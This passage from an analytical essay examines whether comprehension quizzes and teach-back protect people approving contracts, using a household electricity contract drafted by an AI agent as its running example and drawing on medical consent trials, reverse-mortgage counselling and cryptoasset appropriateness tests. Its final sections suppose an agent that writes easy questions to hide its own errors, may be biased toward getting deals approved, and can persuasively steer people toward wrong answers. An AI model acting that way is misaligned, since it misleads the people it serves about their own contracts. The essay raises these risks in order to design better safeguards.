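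Letting one test cover several texts has some precedent. The European Commission accepts evidence from tests of similar leaflets in some cases, for example when two medicines belong to the same class or raise the same safety issues. In the United States, the *CONFER OMB Approval Request Memorandum* describes a plan for researchers to test a model drug label, to which companies would add the details of their own products. An agent could use fixed sentences that have already been tested on people, such as "Leaving early costs $__ for each month left, up to $__", and a program could fill in the figures.

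Fixed sentences can explain only terms that somebody expected. Agents are attractive partly because they can negotiate unusual terms, such as an exit fee that doesn't apply if the household moves within the supplier's area. The system would have to explain such a term in new words, and test results for its ordinary summaries might not apply to the new explanation. The provider could tell the approver which sentences are untested, or have a person check them first.

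The provider would also have to repeat the tests. The Commission expects a new consultation when a company makes significant changes to a leaflet. Replacing the language model behind an agent may change every summary the agent writes afterward, and AI companies release new models every few months.

Even a thorough test would use people who are paying attention. Emanuel and colleagues put a timer on every page to encourage reading and told participants to expect a comprehension test. Someone approving a contract on a phone between two meetings may take in much less. Following Willis, an auditor could contact a random sample of approvers the next day and ask what it would cost to leave the contract they had accepted. If they did much worse than the panel, the provider would know its laboratory results were too optimistic.

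### What a passing average hides

Some people will misunderstand a summary that has passed its test, and the result doesn't show which ones. If 176 of 200 panel members understood the exit fee, about 120 of every 1,000 similar households will misunderstand it, and the household with the electricity contract could be one of them.

Some people are also more likely to misunderstand than others. Suppose 152 of the panel's 160 strong readers answer correctly, but only 24 of its 40 weak readers do. The summary passes with 176 correct out of 200, even though 40% of the weak readers misunderstood it. The FDA asks companies to report results for people with low literacy partly for this reason. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, the medium form raised average comprehension considerably, but they report that it neither improved nor worsened comprehension among participants with less education or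 from minority groups.

The European leaflet test can hide just as much. If four of the 20 participants miss each of 15 questions, the leaflet passes, but the 60 wrong answers could be spread so that every participant missed three and none understood the whole leaflet. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the European Commission found after years of testing that the language in leaflets is often still too complex. The problems affected all groups, but particularly the elderly and people with low literacy. Some of those leaflets may be older than the testing requirement, so the finding doesn't show that the tests are useless.

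Participants in Emanuel's trial were as overconfident as the Argentine rheumatology patients. Overall, 95% felt well informed or very well informed. Those who read the long form got a third of the questions wrong on average, yet 93% of them felt that way.

Panel results could, however, help a provider decide what to ask an individual approver. If 12% of readers misunderstand the exit fee and 1% misunderstand the length of the contract, a question about the exit fee is much more likely to catch a mistake. Households planning to move would benefit most from that question, but the panel results wouldn't identify them.

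## Do the checks raise understanding or only the score?

A provider can use panel results to choose which term to ask a household about, but the question is worth the household's time only if answering it helps them understand the contract better. Reviewers of the medical trials have disagreed for years about whether such checks improve understanding. Flory and Emanuel's 2004 review of consent to research included five trials of quizzes with feedback. Scores rose in all five, but Flory and Emanuel warned that the trials may have mistaken rote memorisation for understanding. Someone told that the answer is "$168" can repeat it when asked the same question again without knowing where the figure comes from.

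Two later reviews found very different success rates for quizzes and teach-back. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covered 54 methods of improving consent to research. Three were quizzes with feedback, and only one of those raised scores significantly. The second review, of consent to medical treatment, covered trials published from 2008 to 2018. It included eight interactive methods with a quiz or teach-back, and all eight raised scores significantly, though none of its 52 studies had a low risk of bias.

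### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the difference comes from which trials the reviewers included. Nishimura and colleagues accepted only randomised trials, and only one of the quiz trials from the 2004 review met that standard. They point out that in most quiz trials, only people who fail the first quiz take a second, so nobody can compare them with similar people who had no feedback.

Scores rise in such a design even if the feedback is useless. Suppose everyone knows six of ten true/false answers and guesses the other four, so the average score is 8. The researchers then retest only those who scored below 8, whose average was 6.8. These people know as much as everyone else but were unlucky in their guesses, so they average 8 on the second attempt. The study would report a gain of 1.2 questions even though nobody had learned anything.

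The other two of the three quizzes came from Eyler and colleagues' small study of people with schizophrenia. Staff asked questions while going through the consent information. In one version they gave the correct answer right after each question, and in the other they let the person try first. Average scores were 68% and 67%, compared with 57% for ordinary consent. The two comparisons had only 24 and 32 people, so a gain of 10 or 11 points could easily be chance. The trial of repeat back by Fink and colleagues found a gain of only 3.2 points but counts among the eight successes because it had 575 patients, so the number of significant results depends partly on how large the trials were.

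The 33% success rate for quizzes comes from three trials, one positive and two too small to be conclusive. It isn't evidence that quizzes do worse than better-written forms, which succeeded in 9 of 22 cases (41%) in the same review. The comparison also favors the forms, because most of their trials used imaginary studies, where the pooled gain was about four times as large as in real ones. All three quizzes were for studies people could actually join.

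The perfect record in the later review is also weaker evidence than it looks. The review left out pilot and exploratory studies, so a small preliminary trial like Eyler's would not have qualified. Interactive methods with no quiz or teach-back, such as programs that let patients choose what to look at next, also succeeded seven times out of nine. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 17 interactive methods, there would have been about a 26% chance that neither was among the eight with a check. The results therefore strongly support getting patients to take part, but give much less support to the check itself.

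None of these counts addresses Flory and Emanuel's doubt about what a higher score means. That meaning depends on what people practised and what the researchers then asked them.

### What people practised, and what they were then asked

The table covers six trials in which people answered set questions before researchers measured their understanding. Gains are in percentage points, compared with people who went through the consent process without the questions.

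| Trial | People | Practice | Test of understanding | Gain at first test | Gain at last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taub and Baker, 1983 | 100 | The quiz itself, up to three times | The same quiz | 20 | Not significant |
| Gyomber and colleagues, 2010 | 40 | Questions inside a slide presentation | 26 multiple-choice and true/false questions | 21 | No later test |
| Gordon and colleagues, 2017 | 288 | Questions between chapters of an app | 31 multiple-choice questions | 22 | 10 |
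| Kesänen and colleagues, 2016 | 100 | A knowledge test, a corrected copy and a phone call | 27 true/false questions | 23 | 21, after six months |
| Tait and colleagues, 2009 | 135 | An optional quiz in a computer program | An interview with six open questions | 10 | 6, after two weeks (not significant) |
| Tait and colleagues, 2014 | 151 | Exercises with corrections on a tablet | An interview with six open questions | 8 | 8, after two weeks |

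Taub and Baker's trial is the best example of the sceptics' worry that checks raise only the score. Older volunteers who got anything wrong took the same quiz again, and they ended up with 89% against 69% for the comparison group, but they had practised the quiz that measured their understanding. The trial also found no significant gain in what people remembered later, as you would expect if they had learned the answers and then forgotten them. But a 1981 trial by Taub, Kline and Baker, which corrected people's answers, did improve what they remembered, so the correction may matter more than the repetition.

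Gyomber studied men waiting for surgery to remove the prostate. One group went through a presentation that would not move on until they had answered each question correctly, and a wrong answer sent them back to the information. They scored 78%, while men who had the usual talk with a doctor and nurse scored 57%. When the groups swapped, the men who had started with the talk improved by 11% on average after the presentation, but the scores of the men who had started with the presentation did not change after the talk.

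The swap is evidence against the idea that retaking the questionnaire raises scores by itself, since one group retook it and gained nothing (although at 78% it had less room to improve). The results also fit poorly with the theory that the presentation simply gave away the answers. If it had, the men who saw it second should have caught up with the other group, but a gain of 11 points would have taken them only to about 68%. With about 20 men in each group, though, one group may just have been better at tests.

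Gordon's donor-kidney app lost about half of its advantage over time. Users' scores fell from 20.7 out of 31 to 17.9, while the scores of people who had only the usual education rose slightly, from 13.9 to 14.7. The drop doesn't show whether users had understood the material or memorised it, because people forget both. A bigger problem is that users spent 47 minutes on the app on top of the education everyone received, and that much extra time on almost any decent explanation would probably have taught them something. In the app's favour, it raised scores significantly among people with limited health literacy, whom most of the trials in the later review did not examine separately.

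Kesänen's trial is the hardest for the sceptics to explain, because the gain lasted. The back-surgery patients who had the knowledge test and the nurse's phone call scored 21.6 out of 27 on admission and 20.3 six months later, while the comparison group scored 15.4 and then 14.6. It is hard to believe that patients remembered a list of true and false answers for six months, unless they kept the corrected copy and reread it. The comparison group answered the questions on admission, on leaving hospital and at six months without improving, so seeing the questions again wasn't enough to raise scores. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the test and its corrections from the effect of the call.

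The later review's summaries of the trials by Gyomber, Gordon and Kesänen do not record whether the test of understanding reused the practice questions, so a gain of 20 points could come almost entirely from better understanding or from rehearsing the answers.

Tait's two trials avoid the problem. Patients having a diagnostic heart procedure explained it to an interviewer, who wrote down their answers word for word and scored each from 0 to 2, so they couldn't pass by recognising a phrase from a list. The gains were 8 to 10 points, roughly half of those in the trials that used closed questions. The comparison is loose because the programs differed in many ways, but it is consistent with part of a typical 20-point gain being real and part coming from the question format. Tait's programs also included narration and 3D models, so the exercises may account for only some of the improvement.

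Siu and colleagues (2015) likewise tested recall, asking fifty patients awaiting sinus surgery to list every risk they could remember. Those who had used a program with quiz questions named 4.9 risks on average immediately afterwards, and the others named 3.5. In a later phone call, the averages were 3.2 and 2.9, a difference that could well be due to chance.

### Closed and open questions

The same person can appear to understand much more when asked closed questions instead of open ones. Lindegger and colleagues used both kinds to ask 35 adults in southern Africa about four difficult ideas from a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial. Average scores, out of 1, ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 on the closed questions and from 0.4 to 0.6 on the open ones.

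People's best and worst topics also depended on the type of question. They did best on the closed questions about false positives (the vaccine can make a healthy person test positive for HIV) and worst on those about contraception, but the order was reversed on the open questions. A research team that relied on the closed questions would have spent the least time on the idea that people were least able to explain. For any single idea, the correlation between the two scores was below 0.4, so a person's closed score was a poor guide to whether they could explain that idea.

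MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, ran a cleaner comparison with 80 women in Mwanza, Tanzania. A research assistant read each woman a Kiswahili consent form (4,705 words in the English version) for an imaginary trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. Half of the women, chosen at random, then judged 39 statements true or false. The other half answered open questions, such as what the risks of the study were, and the interviewer ticked off which of the same 39 points they mentioned. The true/false group averaged 32.4 and the open-question group 23.8.

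Guessing could account for most of that gap. If a woman knows 25.8 of the answers on the true/false test and guesses the other 13.2, she will get about half of her guesses right, which adds 6.6 points and brings her score to 32.4. On that assumption, the two groups knew 25.8 and 23.8 of the answers, a difference of only 2.

Guessing doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The same correction lowers Lindegger's closed score on false positives from 0.84 to 0.68, which is still far above the 0.4 people reached in their own words. Some of them must have recognised a true statement they couldn't have produced. In the electricity contract, an approver might agree that "the exit fee depends on how many months are left" but answer "$12" when asked what leaving would cost.

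The spread of scores matters more than the average to a provider deciding about one household. In the Tanzanian study, true/false scores ranged from 23 to 39 and open scores from 3 to 38. A woman who understood nothing would get 19 or 20 of the 39 true/false statements right on average by guessing, so a low true/false score hardly distinguishes poor understanding from none.

Open questions have the opposite bias and can understate what people know. The Tanzanian women did worst on benefits, where one question and a few prompts had to draw out eight points. On whether taking part was voluntary, each of the three points had its own question, and the open group did slightly better than the true/false group (2.4 against 2.2 out of 3). A woman asked to list benefits may know about the free condoms but not think them worth mentioning. MacQueen and colleagues add that some women may have been reticent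 with an interviewer, and they treat open scores as a conservative estimate. In Lindegger's pilot, open scores also correlated more strongly with years of schooling than closed scores did. Open questions could be better at detecting understanding, or they could favor people who are used to explaining themselves.

Narrow open questions avoid most of these difficulties. "What would it cost to leave after month 10?" has one answer, which the approver must produce, and fluency doesn't help. Broad questions still reveal what people leave out, but a missing point should lead to a follow-up question and not count as a mistake.

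Some vaccine researchers have divided the work in a similar way. Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012), in *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, describe a tool with true/false questions for simple points and open scenarios for complicated ones. They think standard true/false forms probably measure only memory. Doctors and counsellors in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda at first objected to the cost, the time and the number of volunteers the tool might exclude. After training and practice, they said that the scenarios had exposed their own unfounded assumptions about what volunteers understood, and that they had to understand the trial much better themselves to use the tool. These comments came from people who had just finished a course on the tool, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy. But an AI system that judges an approver's account of a contract would also need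 to understand the contract well.

### Knowing the facts and drawing the conclusion

A person can know most of the facts in a document and still miss what it means for them. Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, tested 175 patients and caregivers at a children's hospital in Toronto. Each person had read a consent form or watched a video about a registry, a database of medical records for children with one type of arthritis. People answered about 90% of the 11 factual true/false questions correctly. One other true/false question asked whether they were eligible to join, which required comparing the registry's rules with their own diagnosis. About 35% got it right in both formats.

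Random guessing would have scored 50%. Most of these people were not eligible, so a score of 35% suggests that many had wrongly concluded that they were, rather than merely guessed. Chan and colleagues suggest that inference questions may be harder by nature, or that neither the form nor the video made the eligibility rules clear. The families may also have reasonably assumed that they could join the registry because a researcher had approached them in a clinic and explained it to them. Someone whose own agent has just presented them with an electricity contract could similarly assume that the contract must suit the amount of electricity they use.

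This was only one question, so it doesn't show that people get 35% of inference questions right. But a 12-question quiz with a pass mark of 80% would have let most of these families through, since they could miss that question and still score 11. *Understanding Informed Consent*, the Romanian survey of 275 adults, found a similar but weaker pattern. People did well on concrete topics, such as the purpose of the procedure, and less well on abstract ones, such as the consequences of refusing it. A household that refuses new terms keeps its current contract, and a quiz about the new contract could easily leave that out.

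### The same quiz over three years

Few studies have tested the same people on the same questions more than two or three times. In Botswana, Chaisson and colleagues examined 5,555 quizzes taken by 1,835 adults with HIV in a trial of a drug to prevent tuberculosis. To enrol, people had to answer at least 16 of 20 true/false questions correctly. About 80% passed on the first attempt, and nearly all the others in the analysis passed on the second, after talking to a nurse. The researchers later decided to repeat the quiz every six months, with no penalty for failing.

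| Quiz | People with a score | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| At enrolment, first attempt | 1,817 | 80% |
| Second quiz | 1,418 | 63% |
| Third quiz | 1,298 | 72% |
| Fourth quiz | 848 | 76% |

The drop to 63% looks like forgetting, because people who enrolled early took the second quiz about two years after the first. They may also have tried less hard, since people had to pass the first quiz to join the trial but faced no consequence for failing the second. Nishimura's review lists a trial in which paying people improved their recall of consent information, so a score partly reflects how much someone wants to get the answers right.

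The recovery to 76% could reflect better understanding, since nurses went over the relevant points with participants after the follow-up quizzes. It could also reflect familiarity with the statements, which were the same each time, or some of the weaker participants leaving the trial. The study can't separate these possibilities because it had no group that got the nurses' explanations without the quiz and none that got a quiz with new questions.

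People who had passed only on their second attempt did worse for years afterwards. Their odds of passing each of the next three quizzes were about half, or less than half, of the odds for people who had passed first time. This may be because they had less schooling, which also predicted failure. Either way, the provider of the electricity contract would do well to treat a corrected answer as weaker evidence of lasting understanding than an unaided one, and to remind a household that needed correction about the exit fee if it later asks about moving.

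A pass also did not show which points people had missed. At least 90% understood the trial's purpose and most of its procedures, but the share who understood randomisation, placebos or risks was between 44% and 77%.

Some of the wrong answers came from mistakes in the researchers' quiz. The English version included the statement that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage. In the Setswana version, the statement was that the medicine would help protect the liver, so the right answer was "false", not "true" as in the English key. The researchers found this only when they analysed the results, and they corrected the scores. Five of the eight translators who checked the quiz also read its phrase for "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill". Nearly half of the enrolment quizzes were in Setswana. An AI system could offer a contract quiz in dozens of languages, and if one version had a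 similar mistake, approvers would learn something false and be marked right for believing it.

### Few tests of understanding have themselves been tested

A reliable questionnaire gives a person a similar score on different occasions, and a valid one measures understanding rather than, for instance, reading speed. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, examined 148 studies and found only three tools with strong evidence of such properties. The most commonly used tool, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, had relatively weak evidence.

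Many trials don't use an established tool. In the review of treatment consent from 2008 to 2018, 81% of the studies measured comprehension with a tool that was neither validated nor adapted from a validated one. Only 11 of the 52 asked about all four things patients are supposed to understand: the risks, the benefits, the alternatives and the procedure itself. The questionnaires in Nishimura's review had 8 to 80 questions, and some let people look at the form. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, a review of other reviews, found that a lack of standard measures was a theme in 12 of the 16 it covered.

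It is risky to rank the methods by the size of their gains, because Kesänen's 23 points and Fink's 3.2 came from different tests. An easy test leaves little room to improve, and one that closely follows the teaching exaggerates the improvement. A provider also can't borrow a ready-made questionnaire for household contracts, because the established ones ask about matters such as randomisation and the right to withdraw from a study.

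### When practice carries over to new questions

In studies of learning, answering questions from memory usually teaches people more than rereading does. Pan and Rickard's 2018 meta-analysis pooled 192 results from 122 experiments to test whether this benefit extends to questions people have not practised. The average benefit over restudying was 0.40 standard deviations, which means an average person who had practised would do better than about 66% of those who had reread the material.

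Practice can produce more than memorised answers. The benefit of practice carried over well to questions in a different format and to questions that required people to apply or infer something, but poorly to material they had read without practising. Practising questions about the exit fee is therefore unlikely to teach an approver much about the renewal clause, even if both appear in the same summary.

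Pan and Rickard identified three conditions that made carry-over more likely:

- The new question has the same answer as the practice question.
- The practice goes beyond retrieving a bare answer, for example because the feedback explains it.
- The person did well in the practice.

After allowing for the likelihood that journals publish successes more readily than failures, they often found no carry-over when none of the conditions held.

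A contract quiz can rarely meet the condition about answers, because households will face different figures from those in the practice questions. It has to rely on explanation and on people getting the practice right. Feedback such as "You have 14 months left, and each costs $12, so leaving would cost $168. What would it cost after month 20?" gives the approver a reason and a chance to succeed (the answer is $48), while "Wrong, the answer is $168" gives neither. The gate described earlier handles mistakes in the first way, and this research is the best evidence that its approach could teach something. The research is a limited guide, though, because its participants were there to learn the material, and an approver usually wants to finish a purchase.

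### An experiment with the electricity contract

To find out whether a quiz raises understanding or only the score, researchers would have to ask people questions that they had practised and questions that they had not. They could do this with the household's contract and about 1,000 people, divided at random into three groups. Everyone would read the same summary of the four terms and then spend the same five minutes in one of these ways:

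- *Reading.* People study the summary again, along with two worked bills.
- *Recall quiz.* People answer questions such as "What is the price above 300 kWh?" and see the correct answer after each mistake.
- *Inference quiz.* People calculate the bill for 450 kWh and the cost of leaving after month 10. After a mistake, they get an explanation and a new question on the same term.

The reading group matters because in Gordon's and Kesänen's trials, one group got more teaching time than the other. Worked bills also make the reading group a fair comparison, because in Bennett's trial of spinal injections, diagrams did about as well as having patients repeat the main points.

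Everyone would then take the same final test with the summary still on screen, as it would be for a real approver. They would type their answers, so they couldn't recognise the right one in a list of options.

| Question in the final test | Answer | How it relates to the inference quiz |
|---|---|---|
| What would the bill be for 450 kWh? | $132 | The same question |
| What would the bill be for 520 kWh? | $160 | The same calculation with a new figure |
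| Your daughter moves out, and your monthly use falls from 450 to 350 kWh. How much less will you pay each month? | $40 | A new use of the price term |
| After month 18, another supplier offers to charge you $10 a month less. Would you save money over the last six months by switching? | No, you would lose $12 ($72 in fees to save $60) | A new use of the exit fee |
| You will be abroad for the whole of the last month. Can you wait until you get home to cancel? | No, the contract will have renewed | A term that nobody practised |

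If the quiz raises only the score, the inference group will do better than the readers on the first question in the table but not on the others. If it teaches people a calculation, they will also do better on the 520 kWh question. If it helps them understand the prices, they should do better on the question about the daughter, which people will answer with $24 if they don't realize that the last 100 kWh cost 40 cents each. An improvement on the renewal question would suggest that the quiz made people read everything more carefully, since none of them had practised that question.

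The question about 450 kWh should come last, because it reminds people of the explanation they received. People who did not write the practice questions should write the final test, and whoever marks it should not know which group each person was in.

Suppose 55% of the readers answer the 450 kWh question correctly and 55% answer the 520 kWh question correctly. In the inference group, which practised the 450 kWh question, 95% get that one right and 65% get the 520 kWh question right. Researchers who asked only the practised question would report a gain of 40 points, though the gain on the new figure was only 10 points. To reliably detect a gain from 55% to 65% on a single question, they would need about 370 people in each group, or slightly over 1,100 across three groups.

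A fourth group could explain the contract to an AI system, which would correct them. The researchers could then test teach-back with the same questions as the quizzes, which the medical trials have hardly ever done. They could also test everyone a month later, without warning and with new figures. Forgetting is less serious for a household than for a patient, because the household can still look up the contract. But its members need to remember that there is something to look up. Someone who has forgotten the $12 but remembers that leaving earlier costs more will check before booking a removal van.

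## Who writes the questions, and do checks stop bad deals?

A comprehension check should teach people the terms and stop them from agreeing to a deal they would refuse if they understood it. A quiz on a household electricity contract could teach every approver how the exit fee works and still not change anybody's decision. The medical trials provide a fair amount of evidence on teaching but little on stopping bad deals, and the researchers who ran them generally had reason to hope that clearer explanations would not put people off.

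### Why steady enrolment is ambiguous

Nishimura and colleagues tracked enrolment as well as understanding. Among the trials that recruited for a real study, better consent procedures left enrolment unchanged or increased it, with one exception. They think this should reassure investigators who might worry that a clear explanation will reduce the number of volunteers.

The same result should worry anyone who wants a check to stop bad deals. If many people misunderstand what they are joining and correcting them changes nobody's mind, they may not have absorbed the corrections, or they may have decided before the explanation began. The misunderstandings may also not have mattered, because an ethics committee had already rejected the worst studies and well-informed people also had good reasons to join. No committee screens electricity contracts, so a household can't assume its misunderstandings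 are harmless.

The exception was a 1986 trial by Simes and colleagues with 57 cancer patients. Doctors in one group followed a procedure that ensured full disclosure, and their patients scored 74% for understanding, against 62% for the others. Fewer of them enrolled, as you would expect if some patients had been agreeing because of something they hadn't understood. But the trial was small, and the fuller disclosure may have frightened patients as much as it informed them.

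Trials of this size are too small to reliably detect a modest effect on decisions. Suppose 30% of approvers misunderstand the exit fee, a check corrects half of them, and one in ten of those then refuses the contract. Acceptance would fall by 1.5 percentage points, say from 80% to 78.5%. Researchers would need about 11,500 people in each group to detect that reliably. The largest of these trials, Fink's trial of teach-back, had 575 patients in total.

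The overall acceptance rate is also a poor measure, because a good check would lower acceptance only of bad deals. Researchers could tell people about the flat rate that the household's agent refused, and give each person one of two invented sets of past bills. In one set, the household uses 300 kWh a month and the contract saves it $12 a month compared with the flat rate. In the other, it uses 500 kWh and the contract costs it $12 a month more. Half of the people with each set of bills would take a quiz before deciding. If the quiz works, it will lower acceptance among people with the 500 kWh bills and leave it about the same among those with the 300 kWh bills. If acceptance falls equally in both groups, the quiz has only made people less willing to accept the contract, whether or not it is a good deal.

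### Ten questions before a reverse mortgage

Outside medicine, the best-established check of this kind comes before a reverse mortgage, a loan that lets older homeowners borrow against their house without monthly repayments. The loan and its accumulated interest fall due when the borrower dies, sells or moves out. Until then, the borrower must pay the property taxes and insurance and maintain the house, or the lender can foreclose. Anyone who wants the federally insured version must be at least 62 and first have a session with an approved counsellor, according to *HECM 101*, training slides from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

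Under HUD's *Handbook 7610.1* (2023), the counsellor asks ten questions during the session, and the client should answer at least five correctly to receive a certificate. The list includes these, slightly shortened:

- Who owns your house when you have this loan?
- Can the lender require you to make monthly payments?
- What responsibilities do you still have as a homeowner, and what may happen if you don't keep them up?
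- What happens if you use up all the money?
- If your spouse is not a borrower, how will this affect their ability to stay in the house should you leave?

HUD wants the exchange to feel more like teach-back than an exam. Counsellors must tell clients to expect questions, but must not present these as something the client has to "pass". If an answer is wrong, the counsellor can give a prompt, rephrase the question, or explain the point and ask again. If an adult child is in the room, the counsellor asks them to let the homeowner answer. A client who still gets fewer than five right can have another session, perhaps at a different time of day or with someone they trust.

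Five out of ten is a low bar for a loan against someone's home. A client could pass by knowing who owns the house and how the payments work, without knowing that they can lose the house if they don't pay property tax. The counsellor should go over each wrong answer before moving on, but the client doesn't have to understand the correction to get the certificate.

HousingWire's *New Protocol Counselors Not Able to Withhold HECM Certificate* reported that, under HUD's plans, counsellors would have to issue the certificate to clients who failed but still wanted to proceed. HousingWire's later *New HUD Guidelines Give Counselors Ability to Withhold HECM Certificates* carried HUD's correction that counsellors must withhold it. Under the version first reported, a flag on the certificate would have warned lenders that the client understood little. Lenders preferred the stricter rule, because they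 might have been held responsible for going ahead with a flagged client. As Dougherty's account of consent implies, a failed check gives the seller knowledge that it may not want.

HUD also tries to keep lenders away from the counsellor who checks the borrower's understanding. According to the National Reverse Mortgage Lenders Association, lenders may not help a borrower schedule the counselling session and, under a 2008 HUD letter, may no longer pay for it. HUD's *HECM Counseling Session Requirements* (2011) allowed the lender to send the client the loan comparisons for the session, but the 2023 handbook requires the counsellor to provide them independently of the lender's documents.

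Lenders can still coach borrowers. All Reverse Mortgage Company's undated *Reverse Mortgage Counseling Checklist* lists the counsellor's questions with model answers. The lender seems to have copied the questions from an earlier HUD list, because one still includes an instruction to tailor the example to the client. Some answers also promote the loan. When asked what it will leave for their children, borrowers can say there will be less, but that they won't have to take money from their children now.

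A client who recites that answer gets the question right, whether or not they have thought about it. But preparation can also help. In an NRMLA (2023) magazine article, one housing counsellor says clients do much better if they have read the material and gone over it with their loan officer than if they rush into the session.

Even an examiner whom the lender doesn't pay may want the client to pass. Another counsellor in the article says, "We try everything in our power to get that certificate to the client", and adds that people have a reason for wanting the loan. This is humane towards someone who needs money to stay in their home, but it means the examiner starts by assuming that the deal should go through.

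HUD's handbook gives no figures for how many clients fail or how many decide against the loan after the session. Agencies must record the reason whenever they withhold a certificate, so their files should contain part of the answer. Even with those records, it would be hard to tell whether the ten questions had stopped a bad loan, because counsellors also have to discuss alternatives such as moving to a cheaper home or applying for property tax relief. A client who learns about a tax deferral may drop the loan even if they understood it fully.

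### Tests that sellers write

European investment rules generally let sellers write the questions. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on selling investments, a firm that sells a complex product without giving advice must first ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate for the customer, the firm must warn them but can still sell it. EU crowdfunding platforms must give inexperienced investors an entry knowledge test, and those who do badly can also invest after a warning.

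Britain is stricter about cryptoassets such as Bitcoin. A firm has to turn away a customer whose answers suggest that they don't understand the risks. In the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), the regulator describes what it found when it visited a sample of firms. People could pass many of the tests without knowing much:

- Some multiple-choice questions had wrong answers that nobody would believe.
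- In some tests, "all of the above" was right every time it appeared. In another, the right answer was always much longer than the others.
- Some firms asked customers to rate their own knowledge and gave them points for a high rating.
- Some firms drew questions at random from a bank, so a test could cover one risk several times and leave out another.
- Some customers could pass despite a wrong answer that showed they had misunderstood a basic risk.

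The FCA found coaching at another stage too. Ordinary customers may put no more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments, and they sign a declaration about this. When people entered figures that didn't fit the category they had chosen, some firms' software showed a message encouraging them to change the figures. The software kept no record of the original figures.

Many of these firms had never been subject to conduct rules, so inexperience may explain some of the faults. But most of the faults made the test easier to pass, which a firm that earns money from sales would want.

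The FCA also objects when firms use the test to educate customers, because a question that supplies the information can't show whether the customer already knew it. It doesn't object to teaching people before the test, or to telling those who fail which topics to study before they try again. HUD's counsellors, by contrast, teach through their questions on purpose. Testing and teaching conflict when the same question is used for both, and a seller can exploit this by calling a question educational when it gives away the answer.

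Retries weaken the tests further. Firms must lock out customers for at least 24 hours after two failures in a row. The exchange Crypto.com tells customers on its help page, *UK Onboarding Quizzes (Appropriateness Assessment + Client Categorisation)*, that they can try again immediately after one failure but must wait a day after two. Some firms in the FCA's sample eventually shut people out permanently, while others set no limit on retries.

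On a ten-question test with three plausible answers per question and a pass mark of eight, someone who knows five answers and guesses the rest has a 21% chance of passing. With two attempts on the first day and one on each of the next seven days, that chance rises to 88%, even if the person learns nothing and faces new questions each time. The FCA's review gives no pass rates, so it doesn't show how many customers the tests turned away.

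A 2006 pilot programme in Chicago offers better evidence that a check can stop bad deals. It sent risky borrowers and people taking out risky mortgages to a housing counsellor, who reviewed the loan and reported the findings to the state regulator. In *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (2014), Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues found that lending in the area fell by half, largely because lenders that specialised in risky loans left and fewer subprime borrowers (people with poor credit) took out loans. They estimate that predatory lending had raised default rates among subprime borrowers by about a third.

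The Chicago counsellors reviewed loans but did not test whether borrowers understood them. The programme seems to have worked mainly by driving away sellers who did not want an outsider to examine their loans, and it probably also stopped some good loans. A test that the seller writes and marks itself would not deter sellers in this way, because it involves no outsider.

### When the agent writes its own exam

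The household's agent may have negotiated the terms, written the summary and set the questions, in which case a single mistake can affect all three. This is a risk even though the agent works for the buyer and so might seem a safer choice than a cryptoasset firm to set the questions.

Suppose the agent's summary is "The contract lasts two years. Electricity costs 24 cents per kWh for the first 300 kWh a month and 40 cents for each kWh after that. Leaving early costs $12 for each month left." The agent then writes its quiz from this summary.

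| Term in the contract | In the summary? | Question in the quiz | Approver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prices | Yes | What is the bill for 450 kWh? | $132, correct |
| $12 a month exit fee | Yes | What would it cost to leave after month 10? | $168, correct |
| 24 months | Yes | How long does the contract last? | 24 months, marked correct |
| Renews for 12 months unless the customer cancels 30 days before the end | No | None | None |

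The approver answers all three questions correctly. Two of them are already inference questions, so better question design would not have exposed the gap. Near the end of the second year, the approver finds a supplier that would charge $10 a month less and decides to switch when the contract ends. They cancel a week beforehand, which is too late, so the old contract renews for another year and costs them $120 more than the new one would have. The contract doesn't make clear whether the exit fee also applies in the renewed year. If it does, leaving at once would cost $144, so they are better off staying.

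A misreading would be worse than an omission. If the agent misreads the contract as ending after 24 months, it may ask what happens if the customer does nothing and expect the answer "it ends". It will then mark down and "correct" an approver who has read the contract and says that it renews. Teach-back has the same weakness, because the agent compares the approver's account with its own reading of the contract.

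The agent could be biased as well as mistaken, since its provider might earn a commission on each completed contract or might have trained it to get deals approved. A quiz written by the agent is least likely to cover the agent's own mistakes. Without lying, the agent could ask easy questions, as some of the cryptoasset firms did, and leave out the one about the refused flat rate, which might show that it had chosen badly.

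### How easily an AI examiner could lead people

An AI system that explains the contract and discusses wrong answers also has many chances to influence the decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

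The advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI systems could supply and how quickly. They kept it even after the experts practised with a coaching tool that let them play against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. But coached experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. This suggests that an AI examiner should keep its explanations short and let the approver answer before it comments on the deal's merits.

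A study of quiz-takers is closer to a comprehension check. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while chatting with a human or a language model that tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money for success, but the model was better at getting people to follow its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. People's scores rose when the model steered them towards right answers and fell when it steered them towards wrong ones.

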